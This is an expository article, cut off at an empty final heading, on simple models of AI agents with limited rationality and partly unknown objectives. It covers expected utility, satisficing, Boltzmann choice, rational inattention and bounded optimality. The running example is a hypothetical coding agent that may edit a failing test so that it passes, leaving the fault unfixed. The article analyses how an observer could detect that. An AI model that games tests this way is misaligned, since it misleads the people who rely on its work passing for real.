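# Simple models of AI agents with limited rationality and partly unknown objectives

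## What a simple model of an AI agent contains

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task by choosing its own actions, with little step-by-step direction. Examples include a language model that edits files and runs programs, and a program that places orders on an exchange. People who deploy, test or supervise an agent have to predict what it will do, though they usually know only part of what it is pursuing and know that it reasons with limited information and computation. One way to predict its actions is to use a simple model. The modeller assumes that the agent pursues some objective, adds a rule for how imperfectly it does so, and works out which actions follow. Economists and psychologists built models of this kind for human beings decades before there were AI agents.

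Someone who models a system as an agent claims only that it behaves roughly as if it had the objective the model assigns to it. This implies nothing about the system's inner life, and it doesn't require a utility function somewhere in the system's code. Observation can show the claim to be wrong.

### Situations, beliefs, objectives and policies

The model contains a set of situations and the actions available to the agent in each one. An action may lead to any of several outcomes, and the agent's beliefs are the probabilities it assigns to them. Its objective is whatever the modeller takes its choices to promote, written as a utility function that gives higher numbers to outcomes that serve the objective better. Its policy is the rule or probability distribution by which it picks an action in each situation. An outside observer can see only the policy, and only in situations where someone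 has watched the agent act.

Expected utility ties these parts together. For an action a in a situation x,

EU(a, x) = Σ P(s | a, x) × u(s),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes s, P(s | a, x) is the probability the agent gives to outcome s if it takes action a, and u(s) is the utility of that outcome. A perfect maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

A model of an agent needs both an objective and a choice rule, which turns the objective into predicted actions, including errors. Even agents that make no errors can act differently with the same utilities and beliefs if they follow different choice rules. For example, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, by the economist Herbert Simon (1955), describes one rule that maximizes expected value and another that picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Simon also lists the set of actions the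 agent actually considers, which is easy to overlook and may be smaller than the set available to it.

### A coding agent and a failing test

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests, and one test fails. The agent can repair the code, edit the test so that it passes, or ask for help. The programmer guesses that the agent's objective is either to produce working code (W) or to get the tests to pass with little work (P).

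| Action | Utility under W (working code) | Utility under P (passing tests, little work) |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the code | 1 | 0.8 |
| Edit the test | 0 | 1 |
| Ask for help | 0.5 | 0 |

These are expected utilities, already averaged over outcomes. Editing the test leaves the fault in place, so it is worthless under W, but under P it is the easiest way to get a pass. Repairing the fault also produces a pass but takes more work, so its utility under P is 0.8.

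A perfect maximiser of W always repairs the code, a perfect maximiser of P always edits the test, and neither asks for help. Only the order of the numbers in a column affects what such agents do, so the P agent would still edit the test if the 0.8 were 0.1 or 0.99. The sizes of the numbers also matter if the model allows for error, as in Boltzmann choice, where better actions are more probable but worse ones still happen.

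The same edit is a blunder under W and a success under P, so whether an agent looks irrational depends on the objective an observer judges it by. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) argue in *(Ir)rationality in AI* that language models appear irrational partly because researchers judge them by measures that differ from what their training rewarded.

### Three things the modeller may not know

Real agents rarely maximise perfectly. Simon objected that the "economic man" of standard theory knows too much and calculates too well. In a RAND Corporation draft, Simon (1953) described his subject as choice by organisms of limited computational ability. From 1957 the idea was called bounded rationality, meaning choice that makes sense given the information and computing power an agent actually has.

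The rule most associated with Herbert Simon is satisficing. The agent examines options one after another and takes the first that reaches its "aspiration level", a standard of good enough. In Simon's example, a person selling a house sets an acceptable price and takes an offer that meets it, without waiting to find out what the best offer would have been. The aspiration level rises when acceptable options are easy to find and falls when they are not. Satisficing can greatly reduce the amount of search. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allows about 10²⁴ legal variations, but by searching only for clearly won positions, he analysed two middle-game positions with fewer than 100 lines of play in each. The rule also creates a difficulty for the modeller, because when several options are good enough, the choice depends on the order in which the agent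 examines them, and Simon admitted that he had no theory of that order.

Some later writers set a stricter standard, bounded optimality, which requires an agent to do at least as well as any other agent with the same computational resources. This is a reasonable target for designers but less useful to forecasters, because a deployed agent may not use its computation well.

If the coding agent edits the test, the programmer can explain it in at least three ways. The agent may be pursuing P. It may be pursuing W but have thought the test was out of date because nobody gave it the specification. Or it may be pursuing W with access to the specification and all the code, but have stopped searching before it found the fault.

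The last two are easy to confuse because in both the agent doesn't know where the fault is. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Foundations of rational agency*, part of a research agenda on cooperation between AI systems, offers a useful way to distinguish them. Unlike an ideal reasoner, a real one doesn't know everything that follows from its evidence. For example, most people are unsure of the ten-billionth digit of π, though its value follows from mathematics they already accept. They need more calculation rather than another document. A real reasoner also works with an incomplete list of hypotheses, so it may never consider the true cause of the failing test.

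Giving the agent the specification fixes the missing information, and a longer search may fix the missing computation, but neither changes an objective of P. Yet the agent takes the same action in all three cases, so an observer cannot distinguish an agent's objective from its limits using behaviour alone, without further assumptions.

### Scoring a model on choices it has not seen

A modeller who can pick the utilities after seeing the agent's choice can explain any of the three actions, because each is optimal under some objective. A good fit to past behaviour is therefore weak evidence for the model. The usual remedy is held-out prediction, which means fitting the model on some situations and testing it on others.

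Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, pooled 13,863 choices people made in 142 two-player games and split them into training and test sets by game, so that every test game was new to the model. The equivalent for a coding agent is to hold out whole software projects rather than individual runs from projects already used to fit the model.

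The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the action the agent took, averaged over the held-out choices. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. In an invented example, the coding agent repairs in seven of ten held-out runs, edits in two and asks in one. A cautious model that gave these actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 scores −0.82 in natural logarithms. A confident model that gave them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 scores −1.40, which is worse than the −1.10 from treating the three actions as equally likely. Yet both models' top guesses are right in seven runs out of ten, so simple accuracy, which depends only on the top guess, would rate them equally. Wright and Leyton-Brown rejected simple accuracy for this reason.

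A perfect maximiser of W fares worst, because it gives edits and requests for help a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The same problem arose in 82% of Wright and Leyton-Brown's games, where every Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which each player replies optimally to the others) gave zero probability to something that at least one person did. To score equilibrium at all, they had to add a chance that players choose at random, and the chance that best fitted the data was well over half.

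d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023), in *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, take such cases as a reason to drop the log score. A model that is nearly right but puts a zero in the wrong place ends up level with one that is wildly wrong. The summed score also grows with the number of observations, and even a perfect prediction does not score zero. Underneath lies a deeper objection: the standard argument for likelihood assumes that one of the candidate models is true, and simple models of behaviour are almost never true. They recommend the squared distance between predicted and observed frequencies.

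Averaging deals with the complaint about sample size, and a baseline deals with much of the one about the missing zero. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure called completeness, which is the share of the gap between a naive prediction and the best achievable one that a model closes. In the invented runs, the naive score is −1.10, the best possible score is −0.80 (from predicting the observed frequencies exactly), and the cautious model closes about 92% of the gap. The squared distance has its own drawback, because it needs several observations of the same situation and an agent at work may meet a situation only once. The infinite penalty seems about right for this purpose, because a model that ruled out test editing badly served anyone who relied on it and then found an edited test.

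Held-out scores can also show whether a model has captured a particular agent or only agents in general. *Amadeus* (2026), a project on modelling individual chess players, scored each player's held-out moves under a model of that player, a generic model, and the models of seven other players. A programmer with two coding agents could run the same comparison.

### Why a simple, wrong model can predict well

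Every free parameter gives a model another way to fit noise in the data. If a model with a dozen parameters is fitted to twenty observed runs of a coding agent, much of what it captures will be noise. A cruder model makes more consistent errors, which often harm predictions about new cases less than erratic errors do.

The strongest existing model that Wright and Leyton-Brown tested had five parameters. They assembled a related model with two parameters that made the held-out choices about 60 times more probable, a modest gain over so many choices. The ranking of models on the fitting data matched the ranking on the test data only 45% of the time, and one eight-parameter model ranked fifth on the fitting data but fourteenth on the test data. However, the highest average scores in the study went to models with seven to ten parameters, whose scores also varied more from one division of the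 data to the next.

The case for simplicity is stronger when the situations themselves change. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared two economic models with two flexible machine-learning methods at predicting what sure payment people would accept in place of a two-outcome lottery. The flexible methods were slightly better for most groups of people when trained and tested on the same group. The researchers then trained the models on some groups, tested them on others, and measured each error as a multiple of the best achievable in the new group. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile was 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory, one of the economic models, and 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, one of the flexible methods. The economic models' advantage almost vanished when every group had faced the same lotteries, so they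 seem to help more with unfamiliar choices than with unfamiliar people.

All of this evidence concerns human beings, and whether it carries over to AI agents is an empirical question. The failing-test example shows the reason behind it, however. Suppose the programmer makes the test file read-only. A table of how often the agent repaired, edited and asked in the past has no entry for this new situation. Objective P still gives a prediction. The agent can no longer edit the test, and repairing scores 0.8 while asking scores 0, so the agent repairs the code.

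A model is simple in this sense if it rules out possible behaviour, which having few parameters does not guarantee. Liang describes a test of restrictiveness that fits a model to randomly generated behaviour. A score of 0 means the model can fit anything, and a score of 1 means it fits random patterns no better than a crude baseline. A popular version of prospect theory scored only 0.28 on two-outcome lotteries, so its excellent fit to real choices in that setting may be due in large part to its flexibility.

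### Predicting the agent and finding out what it is after

A model like this can be used to predict what the agent will do or to infer its objective, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. When the test file is read-only, a perfect maximiser of W and a perfect maximiser of P both repair the code. A programmer can therefore predict the repair without knowing which objective the agent has, but seeing the prediction come true does not help identify that objective. To do that, the programmer has to find a situation in which W and P lead to different actions.

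Parameters that predict well can still mislead anyone who reads them literally. In Wright and Leyton-Brown's five-parameter model, some players choose at random, some respond to the random players, and some respond to that second group. The best fit implied that the most sophisticated players greatly overestimated how often the group below them made errors. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that this result came from an omission in the model rather than from human psychology, because sophisticated players might be responding to a mixture of both lower groups. A model with that mixture predicted better with fewer parameters and without the odd belief. Similarly, when a utility function is fitted to an AI agent's choices, the fitted numbers may reflect something the modeller left out.

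## Choice with random error and with limited information

Boltzmann choice gives every action some probability, so it avoids the zeros that ruin the score of a perfect-maximiser model. The probability of an action a is

p(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(b)),

where U(a) is the expected utility of a, the sum runs over all the available actions b, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. Economists call the rule logit choice, and machine-learning researchers call it softmax.

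The ratio of two actions' probabilities is exp(β × the difference in their utilities), so only differences in utility affect the probabilities. At β = 2, an action whose utility is higher by 1 is about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen. Doubling every utility has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β can be interpreted only if the scale of the utilities is known.

For the coding agent with the failing test, the rule gives these probabilities:

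| Action | W, β = 2 | W, β = 10 | P, β = 2 | P, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the code | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Edit the test | 0.09 | under 0.001 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Ask for help | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.07 | under 0.001 |

Errors that lose less utility are more common. An agent pursuing working code (W) asks for help more often than it edits the test, because asking loses 0.5 and editing loses 1. Even at β = 10, an agent pursuing easy passes (P) repairs the code in 12% of runs, since repairing is nearly as good as editing. The sizes of the utilities now matter too. If repairing were worth 0.1 under P instead of 0.8, the agent at β = 2 would edit with probability 0.77 instead of 0.55.

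On the ten invented held-out runs from the previous section (seven repairs, two edits, one request for help), W at β = 2 scores −0.91. P at β = 2 scores −1.07, barely better than a model that treats the three actions as equally likely.

The exponential form can be derived in at least three ways. The derivations make different assumptions about the agent, and their predictions differ once the modeller changes the options or the agent's information.

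### Noise in the utilities

In a random utility model, each action's utility is a fixed value plus a random error. The agent draws new errors every time it chooses and takes the action with the highest utility. The distribution of the errors determines the choice probabilities. The Boltzmann rule follows exactly if the errors are independent and have the type 1 extreme-value distribution, in which an error falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−βx)).

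To see why, suppose the error on repairing is e. The agent repairs if the error on every other action b is below U(repair) − U(b) + e. For each b this has probability exp(−exp(−β(U(repair) − U(b) + e))). The errors are independent, so these probabilities multiply and the inner exponentials add. Averaging over e then gives 1 / Σ exp(β(U(b) − U(repair))), where the sum includes repairing itself. This is the Boltzmann probability of repairing. The standard deviation of the errors is about 1.28/β. At β = 2 that is 0.64, which is large for utilities that run from 0 to 1.

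The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 without mentioning noise. He assumed that the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on which other options are available, an axiom called independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the axiom holds, each option has a fixed positive weight, and the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of the available options. The logarithm of the weight can then be interpreted as β times the option's utility. The economist Daniel McFadden made the rule a standard tool for studying real choices, beginning with the working paper *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972).

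Luce's axiom also predicts choices in new situations. If the programmer makes the test file read-only, the probabilities of the two remaining actions keep their old ratio. At β = 2, the W agent then repairs with probability 0.73 and asks with probability 0.27, compared with 0.83 and 0.17 for the P agent. Both usually repair, as perfect maximisers would, but the W agent, which cares about working code, asks for help more often.

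The weak point of the random-error model is the distribution it assumes for the errors. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, cite proofs that independent errors produce the logit rule only if they follow the extreme-value distribution, and add that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why they should. McFadden pointed out in his 1976 survey, *Quantal Choice Analysis*, that analysts can use or misuse the formula without any theory of choice. A good logit fit to an agent's behaviour is therefore poor evidence that the agent computes utilities and adds noise to them.

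The error term can also represent either randomness in the agent's choices or a consistent response to something the programmer can't see, such as a comment in the code. The formula is the same in both cases. With an AI agent, the programmer can often tell which it is by running the agent again from the same starting point, because only an agent that chooses randomly will act differently in some of the reruns.

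### The most random policy with a given average

The second derivation makes no claim about how the agent errs. Suppose a modeller knows only that the agent achieves an average utility of 0.79 under W. Many policies would achieve this average, such as repairing in 58% of runs and asking for help in the other 42%. But a modeller who predicts this policy also claims that the agent never edits the test, and the average is no evidence for that claim.

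The least committal prediction is the policy with the highest entropy, −Σ p(a) ln p(a), among those with the required average utility. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. The modeller finds this policy by maximising entropy plus β times the average utility, where β is a multiplier chosen to give the required average. Setting the derivative to zero gives ln p(a) = β × U(a) + a constant, which is the Boltzmann rule. An average of 0.79 requires β = 2. The resulting policy has an entropy of 0.83, compared with 0.68 for the policy that never edits.

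In this reading, β summarises what the modeller knows about the agent's performance, and the randomness represents the modeller's uncertainty. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) distinguishes this use of the mathematics as a principle of estimation from its use as an account of how an agent with limited resources decides.

### Utility minus the cost of leaving a default

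For that second use, Ortega and Braun start with an agent that already has a default policy, p0, which is what it would do before spending any effort on the decision at hand. Moving away from the default is costly. They assume that the cost of bringing about an event depends only on its probability, that costs add up over successive steps, and that less probable events cost more. Only a logarithm meets these conditions, so the cost is −(1/β) ln p. The agent then maximises

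Σ p(a) × U(a) − (1/β) × Σ p(a) × ln[p(a) / p0(a)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from the default, in units called nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Setting the derivative to zero gives

p(a) = p0(a) × exp(β × U(a)) / Σ p0(b) × exp(β × U(b)).

If the coding agent's default is to repair with probability 0.2, edit with probability 0.2 and ask for help with probability 0.6, then under W at β = 2 it repairs with probability 0.45, edits with 0.06 and asks with 0.49. These probabilities depart from the default by about 0.19 nats. Each nat carries a penalty of 1/β = 0.5 units of utility, so the agent's average utility rises from 0.5 to 0.69, with a penalty of about 0.09. Always repairing would give an average utility of 1 but would depart from the default by 1.61 nats, leaving a net value of only 0.20, compared with 0.5 for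 keeping the default.

With a uniform default, this formula reduces to the ordinary Boltzmann rule. With any other default, an agent with β = 0 follows that default and may be entirely predictable, whereas under the ordinary rule it would choose uniformly at random. A forecaster who expects careless agents to behave randomly may therefore be wrong if they make the same careless choice every time.

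The default policy also makes preferences harder to infer from behaviour, because a habit and a preference can produce the same probabilities. An agent that had a uniform default and valued asking for help at 1.05, slightly more than repairing the code, would also choose with probabilities 0.45, 0.06 and 0.49. One way to distinguish the two is to give the agent a reason to try harder. If this raises β, an agent that pursues W will ask less and repair more, while an agent that prefers asking will ask more.

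Ortega and Braun suggest that the agent searches at random until its resources run out and takes the best action it has found, and that the formula describes the pattern an observer sees. This is their answer to a familiar objection to this kind of model, that an agent too limited to find the best action could hardly solve a harder problem that includes the effort of looking for it. On their account, the agent doesn't have to solve that problem. The formula doesn't account for some good actions being much harder to find than others, which matters a great deal in practice and is the subject of the next section.

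### Choosing what to find out

Ortega and Braun leave the default policy to the modeller, but economists who study rational inattention derive it from the agent's beliefs. Christopher Sims introduced rational inattention in *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), where he proposed that a person's actions can depend on observations only through a channel of limited capacity, like a slow internet connection. The person cannot take in everything, so the important decision is what to pay attention to. According to *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017), one attraction of the approach is that it derives random choice, whereas other models assume a certain amount of randomness.

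Matějka and McKay worked out what this implies for a choice among separate options. Their agent has prior beliefs about how good each option is. It can reduce its uncertainty in any way it likes before taking the option that looks best, but each unit of information reduces its payoff by λ. If it learns by asking yes-or-no questions, the total reduction is proportional to the expected number of questions. The resulting choice probabilities have the same form as Ortega and Braun's, with 1/λ in place of β, but p0(a) is now the agent's average probability of taking a across all the situations it thinks it might be in. This depends on its beliefs and on λ, so the modeller can't choose it freely. If the agent has no reason beforehand to distinguish between the options, p0 is uniform and the choice probabilities follow the ordinary Boltzmann rule.

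A variation on the failing test shows what this adds. Suppose the agent pursues W but doesn't know whether it is able to repair the fault. Repairing is worth 1 if the fault is repairable and 0 if it isn't, asking for help is worth 0.5 in either case, and editing the test is worth 0. At λ = 0.5, which corresponds to β = 2, Matějka and McKay's conditions give the following behaviour:

- If the agent thinks the chance that the fault is repairable is below about 27%, it doesn't investigate and always asks for help.
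- If it thinks the chance is above about 73%, it doesn't investigate either and always attempts the repair.
- In between, it investigates a little and makes some mistakes. At even odds it attempts the repair in 73% of the cases where repair is possible and in 27% of those where it isn't.

The agent never edits the test, because asking is better whatever the state of the code. Under rational inattention, an agent never takes an action that is worse than another in every state, whereas ordinary Boltzmann choice gives even the worst action some probability. Rational inattention therefore predicts random choice only when the agent is unsure about something it would benefit from knowing.

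*Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (Engh, 2025) models an agent that needs attention to tell the options themselves apart. The agent's choices then lean towards the characteristics most common in its surroundings, and it can end up with inferior outcomes that it did not deliberately choose. On this account, a coding agent that has trouble telling test files from program files might edit a test because there are so many tests.

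In *Rational Inattention* (2006), Sims distinguished freely available information that people fail to use from information that somebody has to produce. A drug company's chief executive might order a clinical trial, or step outside to see whether it is raining. If the odds are even beforehand, each yields exactly one bit, but the trial is far more expensive. For the coding agent, the information cost λ is a reasonable way to represent a specification that is already in the repository but that the agent hardly uses. It is a poor way to represent a test suite that takes a day to run, which needs a separate cost term.

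Models of random error and models of inattention also differ in how a new option can affect choice. In a random utility model, adding an option can never make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Matějka and McKay give an example in which it does for a rationally inattentive agent. One action yields 1 in an unlikely state and 0 otherwise, and a second yields 0.5 for certain. The agent takes the second without investigating which state it is in. A third action is then added that brings a large gain in the likely state and an equally large loss in the unlikely one. The stakes now justify investigating, and when the agent learns that it is in the unlikely state, it takes the first action, which it never took before. A coding agent might behave similarly if its developers gave it permission to release software. With more at stake, it would read more of the code, and it might then start making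 repairs it had previously ignored.

*Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2017) generalised the information cost and stated that any rational inattention model of this broader kind is observationally equivalent to some random utility model, and vice versa. The published version (Fosgerau and colleagues, 2020) stated the result for one given prior over states. If an agent's expectations stay the same throughout the tests, the tester may therefore be unable to tell from its choices whether it is noisy or inattentive. To distinguish the two, the tester has to change what the agent expects, for instance by moving it from projects where most faults are repairable to projects where few are.

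### Two ways to edit the same test

Luce's axiom has a well-known flaw, which the economist Gerard Debreu pointed out in 1960. Suppose a traveller takes the train half the time and a red bus half the time, and then a blue bus is added that is identical except for its colour. The axiom requires the train and the red bus to remain equally likely, and since the blue bus is as good as the red one, each option now gets a third. Under the axiom, the traveller therefore takes the train less often, even though the blue bus offers nothing new.

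The same problem arises with the coding agent. It can easily edit the test in two ways, by deleting the line that fails or by changing the value required to pass. If the modeller lists these as separate options, each with a utility of 1 under P, the total probability of editing at β = 2 rises from 0.55 to 0.71 and the probability of repairing falls from 0.37 to 0.24, even though the agent and its task haven't changed.

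The effect gets worse as the list grows. Under W, editing is worthless, and the rule gives it a probability of 0.09. If the modeller lists ten ways to edit the test, their probabilities add up to 0.50, and the model predicts that an agent pursuing working code will tamper with the test in half of its runs. Agents that write text or code can take a huge number of slightly different actions, so a modeller can get almost any prediction by choosing which to count separately.

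One solution is to change the default policy so that the two edits share the probability that the single edit had before. The total then stays at 0.55 however finely the modeller divides the edit. Matějka and McKay prove that a rationally inattentive agent makes this adjustment itself, as long as it knows that the duplicates always have the same payoff. Another solution is to correlate the errors on similar options, as economists do in nested logit and multinomial probit models. Fosgerau and colleagues show that correlated errors correspond to an information cost under which the agent also learns something about similar options when it learns about one. All of these solutions require the modeller to know which actions the agent considers similar. Two edits that look the same to a programmer may be quite different to an agent if a reviewer is more likely to notice one of them.

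### Gaussian noise, thresholds and missing rankings

The oldest random utility model uses Gaussian errors. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed it in the 1920s to explain how people compare sensations. For two options, the probability of choosing the first is Φ(d/s), where d is the difference between the mean utilities, s is the standard deviation of the difference between the errors, and Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Each option can have its own amount of noise, so the model can describe an agent whose valuation of repairing is steady but whose valuation of asking for help varies widely. A later section describes a version fitted to language models.

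The two kinds of noise are hard to tell apart in ordinary comparisons. In a choice between repairing and editing under W, Boltzmann choice at β = 2 gives repairing a probability of 0.88, and Gaussian errors with the same spread give 0.86. The probabilities of large mistakes differ by a much larger factor. If one action is worse by 3, the Boltzmann agent still takes it about once in 400 choices, and the Gaussian agent about once in 2,100. Estimates of how often an agent will do something disastrous therefore depend heavily on the assumed shape of the noise, which is hard to determine from ordinary data.

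Threshold rules replace gradual error with a cut-off. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) models language-model agents that decide which group to join. The agents reliably prefer the better option when it is better by more than ε and may choose inconsistently when the gap is smaller. (Simon's satisficing agent also uses a threshold, but compares each option with a fixed standard.) Guo, Wu and Yiu estimated ε from experiments with older models, at about 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama-3, in units of each agent's share of its group's value.

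Guo and colleagues connect this with Boltzmann choice by setting β = 1/ε, but the match is loose. At a gap of exactly ε, a Boltzmann agent with that β picks the better option only 73% of the time, and it needs a gap of nearly 3ε to reach 95%. The two rules also lead to different predictions about the failing test. With a threshold of 0.25, a W agent always repairs, since the next best action is worse by 0.5. A P agent may repair or edit, since those differ by only 0.2, but it never asks for help. Such definite predictions are useful, but a single request for help from a supposed P agent refutes the model, so in practice the modeller has to add a small chance of error.

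Some inconsistency may come from incomplete preferences rather than from noise or a threshold. An agent has incomplete preferences if it doesn't rank some pairs of options at all, not even as equally good. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a person who has to choose between options she cannot compare. She may pick at random and reverse herself later, and they prove that a machine that learns from her choices will mistake her for a boundedly rational agent. Their result concerns people who supervise AI systems, but a programmer who watches an AI agent could make the same mistake. For example, an agent might not rank leaving a task unfinished against departing from its instructions.

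A small improvement to one option can help tell these cases apart. If a Boltzmann chooser with β = 20 is evenly split between two options, improving one by 0.1 should shift the split to 88–12. An agent that cannot compare the two may well stay near 50–50. An agent with a wide threshold or a low β might too, so the programmer would also need to see how the agent behaves when the gap between the options is large.

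### Language models and the softmax

There are two reasons to expect Boltzmann choice from AI agents built on language models, one fairly good and the other mostly a coincidence of notation.

The better reason comes from how language models are trained. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and adjust the language model to get more reward. Many also penalise the language model in proportion to its KL divergence from the starting version. Ortega and Braun solved this same problem, with the starting model as the default policy, the reward as the utility, and 1/β as the penalty per nat of divergence. The best possible result of the training therefore gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability × exp(β × reward).

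A strong penalty therefore keeps rare behaviour rare even when the reward favours it. Suppose the starting model repairs the code in 999 runs out of 1,000 and edits the test in the other one, and suppose the reward follows P, so that editing earns 0.2 more than repairing. At β = 2, the trained model would still edit the test in only about 1.5 runs per 1,000. Editing would not become as common as repairing until β reached about 35.

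The result applies only where developers use such a penalty, and it describes the optimum, which training reaches only approximately. It also describes the reward on the training tasks, and we can't tell from the formula whether the same reward predicts what the agent does elsewhere.

The weaker reason is that a language model already contains a softmax. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every possible next token and samples one with probability proportional to exp(score/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, Huang, Xia and Kong (2026) use Boltzmann choice between two answers. They call this rule equivalent to a language model's softmax layer and treat temperature as a control on rationality. They offer the rule as an "as-if" description and say that language models have no stable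 utilities of their own.

A language model assigns scores to tokens rather than utilities to actions, although its formula looks like the one for Boltzmann choice. Before any training on rewards, a token's score reflects how likely it is to come next in a text, which has no particular connection with how good it is for anything. Reward training doesn't turn the scores into utilities either. In Ortega and Braun's formula for a sequence of steps, the probability of each step depends on its default probability and on an average over everything that could follow it. A token may therefore score highly because it is a common way to begin a sentence, or because it keeps many good responses open.

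Temperature is not the inverse of β for actions either. Imagine an agent that begins its reply with "Let" 60% of the time and "The" 40% of the time. After "Let" it edits the test with probability 0.55 and repairs the code with probability 0.45. After "The" it always repairs the code, so overall it repairs the code in 67% of runs. If this were Boltzmann choice with a uniform default, repairing would have the higher utility, and making the agent more rational by raising β would make it repair more often. But at temperature zero the agent picks the most likely token at each step, so it begins with "Let" and then edits the test every time.

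The two can coincide when the whole action is a single token, such as "A" or "B" in a multiple-choice question. Even then, results from one set of options prove little, because the formula can fit any probabilities above zero with some choice of utilities. A better test is whether the same utilities still fit when the options change. Huang and colleagues report that language models' answers in simple guessing tasks follow a logistic curve close to the one their theory predicts. The softmax layer alone would not have guaranteed this result.

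### An agent that is wrong rather than noisy

Random error makes an agent's choices inconsistent, while missing or false information often makes them consistently wrong. A modeller who uses the rationality parameter β to account for both will misinterpret the agent's behaviour.

*Goal-directedness*, an essay on how to tell what an agent is pursuing, gives the example of an animal that cannot distinguish sweet berries from poisonous ones. If a sweet berry is worth 2 and a poisonous one −100, the animal does best to avoid both kinds if more than about one in fifty is poisonous. An observer who can tell them apart sees it pass up good food. It does this because it lacks information, not because it chooses at random or dislikes sweet berries. The essay also describes a wasp that flies into a trap baited with sugar water. If the modeller leaves out the wasp's ignorance of the trap, the hypothesis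 that it wants to be trapped predicts its behaviour better than the hypothesis that it wants sugar.

The coding agent can go wrong in the same way. Suppose it pursues W but believes that the code cannot be repaired, because it thinks the fault lies in a library it isn't allowed to change. It therefore values repairing and editing at 0 and asking for help at 0.5. With β = 10, it asks for help in about 99% of runs.

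Suppose the programmer knows that the fault is repairable, assumes that the agent knows it too, and fits β to these runs using the original utilities for W. The best-fitting value is 0, because asking for help is the middle option on those utilities and no value of β can make the middle option the most likely. The programmer concludes that the agent is choosing at random, even though it does the same thing in 99 runs out of 100. Alternatively, the programmer might keep β high and decide that the agent's objective is to ask for help, which is the same mistake as in the wasp example.

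The modeller can fix this by including the belief in the probabilities used to calculate expected utility, and using β only for the remaining inconsistency. This gives the modeller more to estimate, but the belief and the inconsistency respond to different interventions. Telling the agent that it may change the library should turn nearly all of its requests for help into repairs if a false belief caused them, but should have little effect if the agent was asking out of habit.

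Leaving the correction where the agent could find it may not be enough. In the rational inattention example, an agent that put the chance of a successful repair below 27% never looked for more information. If the permission to change the library is in a nearby file that the agent has no reason to open, it will keep asking for help.

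## Choice with limited computation

Suppose the coding agent pursues working code (W) and can take five search steps before it acts, where a step means opening a file or tracing a function call. If the fault is three steps away, the agent finds it and repairs the code, but if the fault is ten steps away, it runs out of steps and asks for help, the best action it has left. Boltzmann choice predicts the same behavior in both tasks, because repairing is worth 1 and asking is worth 0.5 in each.

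Fitting β to the agent's behaviour doesn't solve the problem. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, the best-fitting β is about 1.7, and the model predicts that in every task the agent repairs with probability 0.62, asks for help with probability 0.27 and edits the test with probability 0.12. The real agent never edits the test, and a programmer who knew how far away the fault was could predict every action exactly. Fitting a separate β to the hard tasks is no better, because the agent always asks for help there and the best-fitting β is 0, as it was for the agent with a false belief about the library.

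*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates the same point with two mazes. An agent prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to reach, but heads for the blue star when the route to the orange one is hard to find. The best route to the orange star is the same length in both mazes and differs only in how hard it is to find.

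### The best program for a given machine

Someone who wants to include computation in the model has to decide how the agent uses it. The most demanding assumption is that the agent uses it as well as possible. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define this standard, bounded optimality, by comparing programs instead of actions. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

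l* = argmax V(l, M, E),

where l ranges over all the programs that machine M can run, and V is the expected utility of running l on M in the environments E that the agent will face.

They chose programs because the alternatives set requirements that real agents can't meet. A perfect maximiser would have to choose the best action immediately, but working it out takes time. A program that eventually finds the action that was best when it started may finish too late to be useful, and a chess program of this kind might take 10⁵⁰ times too long over a move. An agent could instead be required to find the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision, but that is often harder than the original problem. By contrast, only finitely many chess programs fit on a computer with eight megabytes of memory, so at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules, even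 if nobody knows which.

Russell and Subramanian work out the best program for some simple cases in which an agent has several decision procedures, each with a running time t and an expected quality q. If there is a known deadline, the agent should run the procedure with the highest q among those that finish in time. If each unit of time instead lowers the value of the decision by c, the agent should run the procedure with the highest q − c × t.

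Suppose the coding agent can ask for help immediately, which is worth 0.5. It can also search first, either for five steps, which finds the fault in half of all projects, or for twenty steps, which finds it in 90%. If the search fails, it asks for help. The short search then has a quality of 0.75 and the long one 0.95. If every search runs its full length, the long search is best when each step lowers the payoff by less than about 0.013. The short search is best between 0.013 and 0.05, and above 0.05 the agent should ask immediately.

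This gives one reason an agent might have a budget of five steps, and it predicts where a well-designed agent will fail. An agent with the short search asks for help whenever the fault is six or more steps away, even when one more step would have been enough, because its program suits the range of projects as a whole rather than each individual project.

### Whether to keep searching

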